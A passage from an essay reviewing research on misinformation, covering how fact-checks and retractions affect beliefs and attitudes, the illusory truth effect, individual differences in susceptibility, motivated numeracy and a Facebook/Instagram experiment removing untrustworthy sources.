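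The largest of these studies suggests that corrections may often have little support to take away. In the last two months of the 2020 US campaign, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, tested 21 widely shared false claims with 17,681 participants. For each claim, people saw nothing, the claim alone, or the claim followed by a PolitiFact fact-check. No fact-check raised false belief. On a 100-point scale, the claims raised false belief by 4.3 points on average and the fact-checks then lowered it by 10.5, so people who saw both believed the claims about six points less than people who saw neither.

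The claims and the fact-checks each changed feelings towards the politicians and groups involved by less than a quarter of a point out of 100. When a false claim doesn't make a politician more popular, we shouldn't expect a correction to make him less popular. People also showed little of the resistance that worldview backfire would require. Fact-checks of claims that favoured Republicans changed beliefs by about the same amount in both parties, and fact-checks of claims that favoured Democrats changed Democrats' beliefs more than Republicans'.

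Lee and Albarracín suggest why single facts have so little effect on votes. In their model, a belief influences behaviour mainly when people have connected it to a decision, and each extra step of reasoning weakens the connection. Beliefs about the outcome of an action, such as "this vaccine causes severe side effects", correlate with behaviour at about 0.30, compared with about 0.12 for beliefs that only describe something. "Crime is rising" is a descriptive belief, and a voter needs several more steps of reasoning to get from it to a vote for Trump.

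Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that Trump's supporters changed their views when they saw fact-checks, even on a claim as central to his politics as fraud in the 2020 election. People can apparently accept a fact and still keep their party. A politician's steady support after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the false claim still has an effect, and even weaker evidence that the correction strengthened it.

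### False accusations against candidates

Experiments with invented politicians avoid this problem because participants have no existing opinion of them. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information continued to affect attitudes after a correction had discredited it. In one design, participants read a false report that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. Even those who also read a correction rated the candidate lower than a control group that had never seen the accusation. Thorson calls these lingering effects "belief echoes". They occurred even when the correction came immediately and, according to the dissertation that first described them (Thorson, 2013), even when people fully believed it.

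Thorson offers two explanations. An echo can be automatic, if the accusation provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the correction and some of the dislike remains. It can also be deliberate, if a voter accepts that the accusation is false but reasons that it must have had some basis. In the dissertation, Thorson found automatic echoes among supporters of both parties, while deliberate ones were more likely when the accusation fitted what people already thought. This might explain why *Did he or didn’t he?* describes the effect of the felon story as limited to candidates from the party participants opposed.

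The deliberate version can be reasonable. Suppose a voter thinks that a quarter of candidates are corrupt, and that 30% of corrupt candidates face a false accusation at some point, compared with 20% of honest ones. When she learns that a candidate has been the target of one, her estimate of the chance that he is corrupt should rise to

(0.25 × 0.30) / (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.20) ≈ 0.33.

But this depends on corrupt candidates attracting more false accusations than honest ones. If a propagandist invents stories about any opponent, corrupt or not, a story is no evidence of whether its target is corrupt, and the estimate should stay at 25%.

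Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, measured such effects in two experiments, with 437 and 517 Americans. Participants read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social-media posts about each. Some candidates faced an accusation of misconduct that was then refuted, some faced an unrefuted accusation, and some faced none. Each participant saw all three types, and the experimenters varied which candidates faced accusations.

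Participants rated candidates with a refuted accusation lower than those with no accusation, with a standardised effect of 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. The effect was 0.27 both half an hour later and after two days. Participants were also less likely to choose the accused candidates in a mock election. Each person rated both types of candidate, so the standardised effects are the difference in ratings divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. They therefore aren't comparable with effects from experiments that used separate groups.

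Unrefuted accusations lowered candidates' ratings by about 1.3 from the ratings participants gave before reading the posts, while refuted accusations lowered them by about 0.4. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the remaining harm, which persisted for candidates whose posts participants later recognised correctly. The harm also didn't depend on participants' political orientation, and the candidates gave few clues to their party, so partisanship can't easily explain it either.

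### Impressions of private individuals

Outside politics, people seem more willing to forgive someone after a retraction. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments, each with about 300 Americans and a different misdeed. Participants read 27 short statements, most of them dull, about a man called John. One group read that he had done something bad and later read a retraction. Another group read the same claim without a retraction, and a control group read something neutral in its place. Participants then rated how likeable John was from 1 to 7.

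| Misdeed | Loss of likeability without a retraction | Loss remaining after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Kicking his dog in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Cutting down his neighbours' tree | 0.69 | None |

The damage that remained after the retraction was statistically significant only for the story about the dog, and Mickelberg and colleagues describe their evidence as mixed. The retraction removed about four fifths of the damage in both the affair and the dog experiments, so the dog story may have left a detectable effect because it initially did twice as much damage. A pooled analysis of the three experiments found no reliable effect, but follow-up tests could not rule out a small one.

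The political accusations may have lasted longer because many people already suspect politicians of misconduct. John was a stranger with no such reputation. Mickelberg and colleagues tried to support each misdeed with a related detail, such as a visit to a marriage therapist, but one detail probably supports a claim less than a general distrust of politicians does. They also cite earlier work in which a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to affect how people judged a patient after it was retracted. The false claim in that work also matched a prejudice that many people already held.

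A correction may also fail to address the part of the impression that matters most. *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, a 2026 dissertation at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, attributes much of a claim's lasting effect to the conclusions people draw from it, such as what sort of person would do such a thing. Corrections changed factual beliefs fairly easily, but they rarely mentioned these conclusions and did not change them. Explanatory corrections did better than simple ones, but they too reduced belief in a claim more than they reduced negative attitudes. This agrees with Mikell and Powell's finding that people reason from false statements they have merely read.

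In the dissertation's experiments on COVID-19, negative claims remained persuasive after a correction, but correcting a positive claim left people with a worse opinion than they had before reading the claim. If this is true of propaganda more generally, a government that exaggerates its achievements risks losing more when the exaggeration is exposed than it gained, while one that smears its opponents keeps part of the benefit. Smearing opponents may still hurt the government, however. In two of the experiments in Thorson's dissertation, politicians also suffered for making false claims.

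### Rumours about a government

In authoritarian countries, the government is often both the target of a rumour and the source of the denial. *A War of (Mis)Information* (Huang 2017) reports two survey experiments on this situation with Chinese internet users. Rumours critical of the government lowered people's trust in it. Official rebuttals generally reduced belief in the rumours but often failed to restore trust. They did restore it when the government presented solid, vivid evidence or when a public figure people saw as independent supported the rebuttal.

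People may stop believing a rumour but still distrust the government if they treat the rumour as a sign of how it usually behaves. Someone might accept that officials did not cover up a particular accident but still think they would have done so if they could. A bare denial gives that person no reason to think otherwise, but strong evidence does, because an open account of what happened shows the government being more candid than the person expected. Partisanship is unlikely to explain the result, since people's trust fell when they read the rumours, so their opinion of the government was evidently not fixed.

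### Whether the correction itself does harm

In most of these experiments, some of the damage from a claim survived a correction. This continued influence on attitudes does not mean that the correction made anything worse. Cohen, Mickelberg, Coppock and their colleagues all included one group that saw no false claim and another that saw the claim without a correction. Comparisons with these groups showed that the claims did some harm and that the corrections reduced it, at least where there was harm to reduce. But the researchers had no group that read only the correction, so they could not tell how corrections affect people who are new to a claim.

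*Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review chapter, suggests comparing people who see a false claim and its correction with people who see neither. Many people have already heard the most widespread false claims, such as the one that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. Repeating such a claim in an experiment and then correcting it may leave them worse off than not reminding them of it.

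By that standard, the French fact-check did harm, since people who read it along with Le Pen's statements were 4.8 points more likely to support her than people who read nothing. The effect seems to come from her words rather than the figures correcting them, but a newspaper that prints a politician's argument at length in order to correct it exposes its readers to both. If they would not otherwise have come across the argument, the editor is right to compare them with people who read nothing. Coppock and colleagues' results are more reassuring, because people who saw both a claim and its fact-check ended up with more accurate beliefs than the control group and almost the same attitudes.

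Wegner and colleagues (1981) tested denials on their own in *Incrimination through innuendo*. They showed people headlines about unfamiliar public figures. Each headline made an accusation, put it as a question, denied it or was neutral. Asking whether a man had links to the Mafia, for example, hurt his reputation nearly as much as saying that he did. Denying the links did less harm, but readers still thought somewhat worse of him than after a neutral headline. The likely reason is inference, as in Prike and colleagues' experiments with doubtful denials. Readers probably assume that a newspaper would not print such a denial unless somebody had cause for suspicion.

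The French experiment also tested accurate figures alone, without any mention of Le Pen or her claims. Barrera and colleagues think that any text about immigration makes voters see the issue as more important, which helps the candidate best known for opposing immigration. If so, the figures should have reduced support for Le Pen by correcting exaggerated beliefs about immigrants, but increased it by drawing attention to the issue.

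The direct evidence for this is weak. Support for Le Pen was 3.0 points higher among people who read only the figures than in the control group, but the margin of error was about 4.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Among the 63% of participants who had overestimated unemployment among immigrants, the increase was 4.8 points, which was statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual.

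To isolate the effect of attention, Barrera and colleagues compared people who gave the same answers about immigrants at the end of the survey. Support for Le Pen was 5.1 points higher among those who had read the figures, a statistically significant difference. But many people in the figures group knew the right answers only because they had just read them. Without the figures, they would have given the exaggerated answers that were more common among Le Pen's supporters. The comparison matches them with people in the control group who already knew the facts and probably liked Le Pen less from the start. It could therefore show higher support among those who read the figures even if attention had no effect.

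The figures were not entirely neutral either. They put unemployment at 18.1% among immigrants and 9.1% among everyone else. A reader who had guessed 40% for immigrants would find the first number reassuring, but the gap might still confirm his view that immigrants are a burden. A better test of attention would give some voters a text that mentions immigration but contains nothing favourable or unfavourable about immigrants.

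Attention remains a plausible explanation. If it is right, campaigns would benefit from provoking the press into covering their chosen subject. There would also be a limit to what a more thorough rebuttal could achieve because, as Barrera and colleagues point out, even a fact-check that answered Le Pen's whole argument would keep voters thinking about immigration. This is a reason for the town council to leave statistics about how rarely refugees commit crimes out of its denial.

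## Intelligence, knowledge and susceptibility

The averages in these experiments may hide people on whom a false claim has almost no effect and others who never stop believing it. Intelligence may not fully explain these differences, because people can be misled in several ways. A resident who hears that refugees poisoned the reservoir may fail to notice that the story is doubtful, believe it more each time she hears it, keep believing it after the council denies it, or accept it because it suits her politics. Psychologists have mostly studied these mistakes separately, and an ability that protects against one may do little against another.

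### Telling true headlines from false ones

In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true or false. Participants got 68% of the headlines right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

The analysis separates discernment, which is how much more a person believes true items than false ones, from a general readiness to call things true. Suppose two people each read ten true headlines and ten false ones. The first accepts eight true headlines and four false ones, and the second accepts six and two. Both accept four more true headlines than false ones, so their discernment is the same, but the second person is more cautious. Researchers who showed them only false headlines would wrongly conclude that the second person was better at telling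 true from false.

The table gives the estimates from the statistical model, on a scale where average discernment was 1.19.

| Characteristic | Discernment | Readiness to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Better analytic thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Headline fits the reader's politics | +0.10 | +0.29 |

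The experiments measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A high score could reflect intelligence, care or both, and Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what the test measures. The link between test scores and discernment does not seem limited to the United States, since *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* cites similar findings from many countries.

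More surprisingly, education made little or no difference to discernment, and more educated people were slightly more likely to call a headline true. Schooling may still improve discernment, because the model estimates the effect of education among people with equal scores for analytic thinking. If school helps by teaching people to think analytically, that benefit appears as an effect of analytic thinking rather than of education.

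Republicans' lower scores may reflect the news they see as much as their judgment. Sultan and colleagues note that false stories in circulation tend to favour Republican positions, while true ones tend to favour Democratic positions. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, everyone read the same invented material about fictional candidates, and party made no difference. Yet the same Republicans did worse than the Democrats on a test with realistic headlines (correlations of −0.24 and −0.31 in the two experiments). The contrast suggests that Republicans are not generally more gullible. Sultan and colleagues also found that seeing a headline's source helped people judge it, especially Republicans.

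### Resisting repetition

Someone who is good at judging headlines might still find a false one more convincing the second time they see it. In theory, intelligence could increase or reduce this effect. More intelligent people remember more of what they read, which should make a repeated statement easier for them to process. But people who stop to reflect might realise that a statement feels easy to process only because they have seen it before.

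De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, looked for such patterns in seven studies with 2,196 participants. In one, 207 psychology students had 12 minutes to work on 45 reasoning problems. They then read trivia statements, and five to seven days later judged whether those statements and some new ones were true. Two other studies used a vocabulary test in which people matched each of 50 words to one of four pictures. The remaining studies used the Cognitive Reflection Test or questionnaires about how much people rely on intuition. Six of the seven studies used trivia statements, and one used political headlines.

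Repetition increased belief in every study. The students, for example, judged 64% of repeated statements to be true, compared with 42% of new ones. But the effect was no larger or smaller in more intelligent people. Across the three studies that tested intelligence, the data were about 21 times more likely if intelligence was unrelated to the size of the effect than if it was related. For the Cognitive Reflection Test, the figure was about eight. People who described themselves as rational thinkers showed a larger effect in one study and a smaller one in another, which looks like chance.

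People don't seem to know how susceptible they are. In *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, participants expected repetition to affect other people more than themselves. They underestimated its effect on both, and their predictions about themselves were unrelated to their actual results.

### Measuring one person's susceptibility

Finding no correlation is weak evidence that none exists if the experiment can't measure each person's susceptibility accurately. A person's repetition effect is the difference between two averages, each based on perhaps ten or twenty answers, so a few lucky guesses can change it considerably.

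Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, tested 166 German speakers twice, about a week apart, using different statements each time. The average truth effect was almost the same in both sessions, at 0.19 and 0.18 points on a six-point scale. But the size of a participant's effect in one session was almost unrelated to its size in the other, with a correlation of 0.04 (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.19). In a second experiment with 116 students, the correlation was 0.12.

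Susceptibility itself might change from week to week, but the measure was unreliable even within a session. When Calio and colleagues randomly split each person's answers in half and calculated the effect in each half, the correlations between the halves ranged from −0.15 to 0.20. One person's score can therefore be nearly useless even when the average effect over many people is quite dependable.

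This noise hides relationships with other traits. If two tests have reliabilities *a* and *b*, meaning the share of the variation in their scores that reflects real differences between people, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*ab*).

If intelligence strongly reduced susceptibility, with a true correlation of −0.5, the expected measured correlation would still be only about −0.09, given a reliability of 0.9 for the intelligence test and 0.04 for the repetition effect. The three studies by De keersmaecker and colleagues had 606 participants in total, so even combined they would have had about a one-in-three chance of failing to detect it.

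However, their measure may have been more reliable than that. In the student study, the repetition effect had a standard deviation of 0.29 across individuals. If repetition had affected everyone equally, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.22, since each student judged ten repeated and ten new statements. The extra spread suggests about two fifths of the variance reflected real differences between students, although some of it could come from differences between the two sets of statements. With a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of −0.5 would show up as about −0.3, which these studies would almost certainly have detected. A strong link with intelligence therefore looks unlikely, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

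Researchers can measure how susceptible each person is to repetition if they collect enough answers. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 200 judgments from each of 543 people in Belgium and the United Kingdom, in five sessions over 33 days. The differences between people were stable. Many consistently showed an effect close to zero, and relatively few showed a large one. A typical experiment therefore probably overstates how much repetition affects most people and understates how much it affects a few.

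Whether repetition makes some people more sceptical is less clear. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, reanalysed eight data sets and concluded that a minority reliably trust repeated statements less than new ones. The longer study found no evidence of such people.

### Knowing that a claim is false

A person who knows the fact that contradicts a false claim may not need much intelligence to reject it, but repetition can still make the claim seem truer to her. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, which used statements that contradicted fairly common knowledge and checked what each participant knew. They call the result knowledge neglect, because people had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects only statements people are unsure about.

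To explain this, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people judge a statement. Take the false statement "A helicopter is an airplane without an engine". Let *K* be the chance that a person retrieves the knowledge that it is false, *F* the chance that she accepts it because it feels easy to process, and *G* the chance that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, fluency matters only when they fail to retrieve the answer:

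P("true") = (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*].

If fluency comes first, a statement that feels easy enough gets a "true" before the person has consulted her knowledge at all:

P("true") = *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*.

Repetition increases *F*. In the table, it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, with *G* at 0.5. These values are invented.

| Chance of retrieving the answer | Accepting the falsehood, knowledge first | Accepting the falsehood, fluency first |
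|---|---|---|
| *K* = 0 | 55% when new, 65% when repeated | 55% when new, 65% when repeated |
| *K* = 0.9 | 5.5% when new, 6.5% when repeated | 14.5% when new, 33.5% when repeated |

The models make the same prediction for falsehoods people know nothing about, and their predictions differ most for obvious falsehoods. If people rely on knowledge first, repeating an obvious falsehood should hardly matter. If they rely on fluency first, repetition should make many more people accept it. The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better.

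*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Shechter and Klauer, 2025) argues that this comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model. The original version assumed that people retrieve a fact equally easily whether they read a true statement or a false one. But a false statement matches the fact in memory less closely than a true one does, and the reader must also notice the contradiction. When Shechter and Klauer allowed for this difference, the two models fitted seven earlier data sets about equally well. Those data could not distinguish the models, partly because many of the "known" falsehoods were not that well known. In the 2015 study, a falsehood could count as known if 60% of an earlier sample had answered correctly.

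Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments with 324 participants in total. In the first, 198 people judged statements that were true, false but plausible, or plainly absurd. Repetition had a standardised effect of 0.37 on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the absurd ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well. The fluency-first model did not, even when Shechter and Klauer let repetition have a different effect on the fluency of absurd statements.

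In the second experiment, 126 German students saw a hint before each statement. A helpful hint for the helicopter statement was that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not. Other hints were about an unrelated topic. The helpful hints made students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not measurably reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though its predictions still differed significantly from the data. Both models also predicted that repetition would affect false statements more than true ones, but it affected true statements more.

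The first experiment is therefore the better evidence for the knowledge-first model, but its result can be read another way. Both models treat knowledge as something a person either retrieves or doesn't. If belief is a matter of degree instead, the same push from repetition could raise acceptance of an uncertain statement from 50% to 58% and acceptance of an absurd one only from 2% to 3%. The change would then be smaller because acceptance of the absurd statement started so low, not because people consulted their knowledge first.

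Whether people consult knowledge or fluency first matters for corrections because a correction gives people knowledge. If they consult knowledge first, hearing the rumour again should have little effect on a resident who remembers the council's explanation about the corroded pipe. If fluency comes first, each repetition could sway her despite what she remembers. The experiments in which feedback made repeated falsehoods less believable than new ones fit the first possibility better. But repetition slightly increased acceptance of absurd statements in Shechter and Klauer's own data, so knowledge probably reduces the effect without removing it.

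Calio and colleagues describe an experiment by Brashier and others in which knowledge tended to protect older adults from the repetition effect, while younger adults showed the effect whether or not they knew the answer. Older people's accumulated knowledge might therefore compensate for a weaker memory, at least for claims about subjects they have had time to learn.

### Changing one's mind after a correction

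Intelligence seems to help more after a correction. Cohen and colleagues cite work linking stronger continued influence to a smaller vocabulary (De keersmaecker and Roets, 2017) and a smaller working memory (Brydges and colleagues, 2018). Vocabulary is a common rough measure of intelligence, and working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* also links attitude change to people's ability to reason, but not to how much they enjoy thinking.

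This pattern makes sense if readers have to hold a claim and its correction in mind together to combine them. But Cohen and colleagues also cite a study in which working memory no longer predicted continued influence once the researchers controlled for how well people remembered the details they had read. Perhaps people with a better working memory do well mainly because they remember more of the correction.

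In their own experiments with fictional candidates, Cohen and colleagues looked at habits and knowledge rather than intelligence. Refuted accusations did more lasting harm among people who said they trusted their intuition (correlations of 0.28 and 0.14 in the two experiments) and less among people who knew more about how digital media work (0.13 and 0.11). The largest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation between people, and the others for 1% or 2%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people who understand social media may be more willing to trust a refutation from a verified source, which would partly explain why the accusations did less harm among them.

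These relationships appeared only in ratings made immediately after participants read the posts. Half an hour or two days later, the harm in a person's ratings of one group of candidates did not predict the harm in their ratings of another. As with repetition, the average effect was clear, but individual scores were too noisy to relate to anything else. We can therefore use these experiments to identify who reacts well to a refutation immediately, but not who will still do so two days later.

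### Age and correction

Because memory declines with age, corrections should wear off faster among older people. The best-known example is Skurnik and colleagues' finding that repeated warnings misled older adults after three days. In Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky's *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, which followed people for up to three weeks, adults over 65 were also less able to keep disbelieving corrected myths. However, Cohen and colleagues found that refuted accusations influenced older participants slightly less than younger ones.

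*The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026) may partly explain the conflict. Its researchers gave 259 people online and 143 people in person the same kind of test, in which a report retracts the stated cause of an event. Among the online participants, aged 21 to 79, age made no significant difference to how well retractions worked once the analysis allowed for how well people had taken in the material. Among those tested in person, aged 56 to 92, retractions became less effective at advanced ages.

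The decline may therefore begin late in life, beyond the age of most people who take part in online studies. Older people who do take part may also be better with computers, or have sharper memories, than others their age. But the two samples differed in more than age, and the study did not follow anyone as they grew older, so it can't show when an individual's decline begins.

Correction can also help people with weaker memory. Di Crosta, La Malva and Palumbo (2026) found in *Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment Can Correct COVID-19 Health-Related Misconceptions* that a simple learning method produced lasting gains in knowledge, even among older people with cognitive deficits.

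### Judging evidence about one's own side

A clever person could also use her intelligence to defend what she already believes. This is the idea behind "motivated numeracy", which Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. Numeracy is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. In 2013, they gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from a fictional study and asked what the results showed. Some participants saw a study of a cream for skin rashes, while others saw one on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduces crime.

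The table below shows how the problem works, with invented numbers.

| | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 54 | 6 | 10% |

Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages. A hasty reader might look along the top row and notice that crime fell in three times as many cities with a ban as it rose in. Or she might look down the first column and notice that crime fell in 120 cities with a ban but only 54 without one. Both shortcuts make the ban look effective. To get the right answer, she has to compare the proportions, which show that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban than in cities without one.

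Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong one of two possible answers, which is worse than chance. The problem was hard even in the non-political skin cream version, where only 48% of people in the top half for numeracy answered correctly, although 75% of those in roughly the top tenth did.

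In the gun control version, only 57% of that top group answered correctly. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. The difference between these gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well on the skin cream problem, so a general difference in ability does not explain the gaps.

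According to Kahan and colleagues, people stop at a shortcut when it gives an answer they like. If the shortcut makes a gun ban look effective, a conservative has a reason to look again, but she will find the mistake only if she is good with numbers. An equally numerate liberal could find it too, but has no reason to check. When the headings are swapped, the shortcut makes the ban look ineffective, and it is the liberal who has a reason to check. Greater ability would then increase disagreement, because it helps people find the right answer mainly when they dislike the one the shortcut gives.

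People could behave like this without wanting to protect their side. Someone who believes, on the evidence she has seen, that gun bans reduce crime has a good reason to double-check a table that seems to contradict this, as a scientist might with a surprising measurement. The experiment compared people by their politics, so it can't separate the effect of party loyalty from the effect of beliefs that members of each party already held.

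It is also doubtful that the result holds generally. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) notes that such findings "do not seem to replicate all that easily" and lists several later studies that did not find them, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021). In 2023, Stagnaro and colleagues took account of concerns about the earlier replications and still did not find the effect. The original estimate's margin of error was almost as large as the effect, so the estimate may well have been too high.

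In the pooled headline data, Sultan and colleagues found that people more readily believed headlines that suited their politics. The data suggest that this tendency may be slightly stronger among analytic thinkers, but the researchers recommend caution because the difference is modest and larger studies designed to find it have failed. Analytic thinkers were still much better at telling true headlines from false ones, and this advantage did not clearly depend on whether a headline suited their politics.

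People probably come across more headlines that suit their politics, and Sultan and colleagues point out that familiarity could partly or entirely explain the preference for such headlines. In the six studies that measured familiarity, participants were much more likely to rate familiar headlines as true, with an estimate of 1.03 compared with 0.29 for headlines that suited their politics. But people may also say that a headline is familiar because they find it believable, so these studies alone can't show whether familiarity causes belief or belief causes reports of familiarity.

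The motivated numeracy experiment measured how people read a table, not whether their beliefs changed, so it does not show that a correction full of statistics would divide the people best able to understand it. That would be a risk if motivated numeracy were strong and common, but Wood and Porter's tests of 52 issues showed that corrections on divisive subjects rarely push beliefs in the wrong direction. The council can publish its water tests without much fear that clever opponents of the refugees will come to believe the rumour more.

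Neither political side seems much more prone to this kind of bias. Sultan and colleagues found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in how far they favoured headlines that suited them. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston also found little evidence of a difference between liberals and conservatives, according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined it.

Age may matter more. Older Americans read and share more political and health stories from unreliable sources, although they do well at identifying false claims in surveys. Lyons (2026), in *Misinformation and the Aging American*, attributes this to motives and circumstances rather than simple cognitive decline. Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, found that older people show more partisan bias when judging the accuracy of political stories and deciding what to share. Older people may therefore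 be better than younger people at spotting a false headline, yet more willing to share one that favors their party.

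## Field experiments and platform data

In most laboratory experiments on repetition, participants read a claim and answer a question about it soon afterward. People on social media scroll past hundreds of posts a day, ignore many of them, and hear some of the same claims from friends or on television. Researchers have tested whether repetition and correction matter in these conditions by changing what people see in their real feeds and measuring their beliefs weeks or months later.

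### Removing untrustworthy sources

One large experiment of this kind ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, first measured how much content all active American adult users saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. According to Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, a page, group, account or website counted as untrustworthy once fact-checkers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, had twice caught it posting falsehoods.

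Posts from untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of the median user's feed on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram, according to Rizoiu. But exposure was very uneven: 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23% of the total, received nearly 80% of this content. An average account in that group therefore received about 13 times as much as an average account outside it. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

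For three months, the researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. This reduced exposure by about 70% on both platforms but had no measurable effect on any of the ten outcomes tracked on each, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, political polarisation and trust in the media. They found no effect even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

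### Objections to the experiment

Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and all the measurements came from Meta's own systems. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for the wider project that includes both studies. The academics had the final say over the preregistered analysis plan and the published text, and they reviewed Meta's code for processing the raw data. These rules make it unlikely that Meta suppressed an unwelcome result, but the academics still depended on the company for access, an arrangement the project's independent evaluator called "independence by permission".

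The definition of an untrustworthy source also leaves out a lot of misleading content. Meta's partners published only about 300 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020. Software matched verdicts like these to other posts and labelled about 180 million pieces of content over the year, but any source the system missed counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID-19 vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those fact-checkers flagged. Some of the unflagged material was true, such as a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Nearly 55 million people on Facebook saw it, though there was no evidence that the vaccine had killed him. Since much propaganda is true but slanted, the experiment tested the removal of only part of it.

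The control group's feed was also unusual. In early November 2020, Meta began introducing 63 emergency measures to slow the spread of falsehoods among all users. A reanalysis of a companion study suggests that these measures reduced the share of untrustworthy content by about 24%, so for part of the experiment there was less to remove than usual. Even without them, the difference between the groups' feeds would have been modest, because the researchers removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook participant viewed each day.

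The experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues only partly answers the concern about heavy users. Its results make a large average change in attitudes unlikely, but a survey can't detect rare and serious harm. If these sources drove one user in 10,000 to violence, that would be about 23,000 Americans on Facebook, but probably no more than one or two people in the experiment. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, a review of earlier research, that harm is most likely in the small group with the highest exposure. They also note that there is little evidence from countries outside the United States and Western Europe, and that the harm may be worse in those countries.

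The experiment also can't undo what people had read before it began. Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Warsaw's *content exposure on social media* that people who see such content already have strong views and may look for material that supports them. If so, removing the posts should not change their minds. But the same result would occur if years of reading these sources had given people those views. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow people from before they first saw the sources.

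### What the laboratory effect would predict

The result may seem to contradict the finding that repetition makes claims more believable. But the laboratory effect, applied to this experiment, predicts a change too small for it to detect. Ye and colleagues found that repeating a headline raised belief in it by 0.17 standard deviations on average. Suppose that one participant in ten would have come across a particular false claim in posts by untrustworthy sources. A 70% cut then spares 7% of participants that exposure, and average belief in the claim falls by

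0.07 × 0.17 ≈ 0.012 standard deviations.

Even with all 16,000 participants in a single comparison, an effect would have to be at least about 0.044 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, unless the researchers used participants' earlier answers to reduce the noise. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but it would have to be more than a third for the predicted effect to reach that threshold.

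Earlier repetition makes the expected effect even smaller because, as Hassan and Barber found, each further exposure adds less to belief. Missing a few more posts would do little to weaken the belief of someone who had already read dozens of times that an election was rigged. Participants could also keep hearing the claim from politicians and friends, which would keep it familiar whatever Facebook removed.

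The experiment is evidence against a stronger theory, that people's false beliefs depended so much on posts from these sources that the beliefs would weaken within three months if people stopped seeing those posts. It provides little evidence about the effect of reading a claim for the first time, and none about the effect of reading a correction.

### Time spent on social media

Researchers can also observe people's habits without changing their feeds. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, did this during the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic. Software recorded how much time volunteers spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. It produced usable data from 624 people in the election study and 1,010 in the pandemic study. Participants also answered surveys every two weeks during the election and every month during the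 pandemic.

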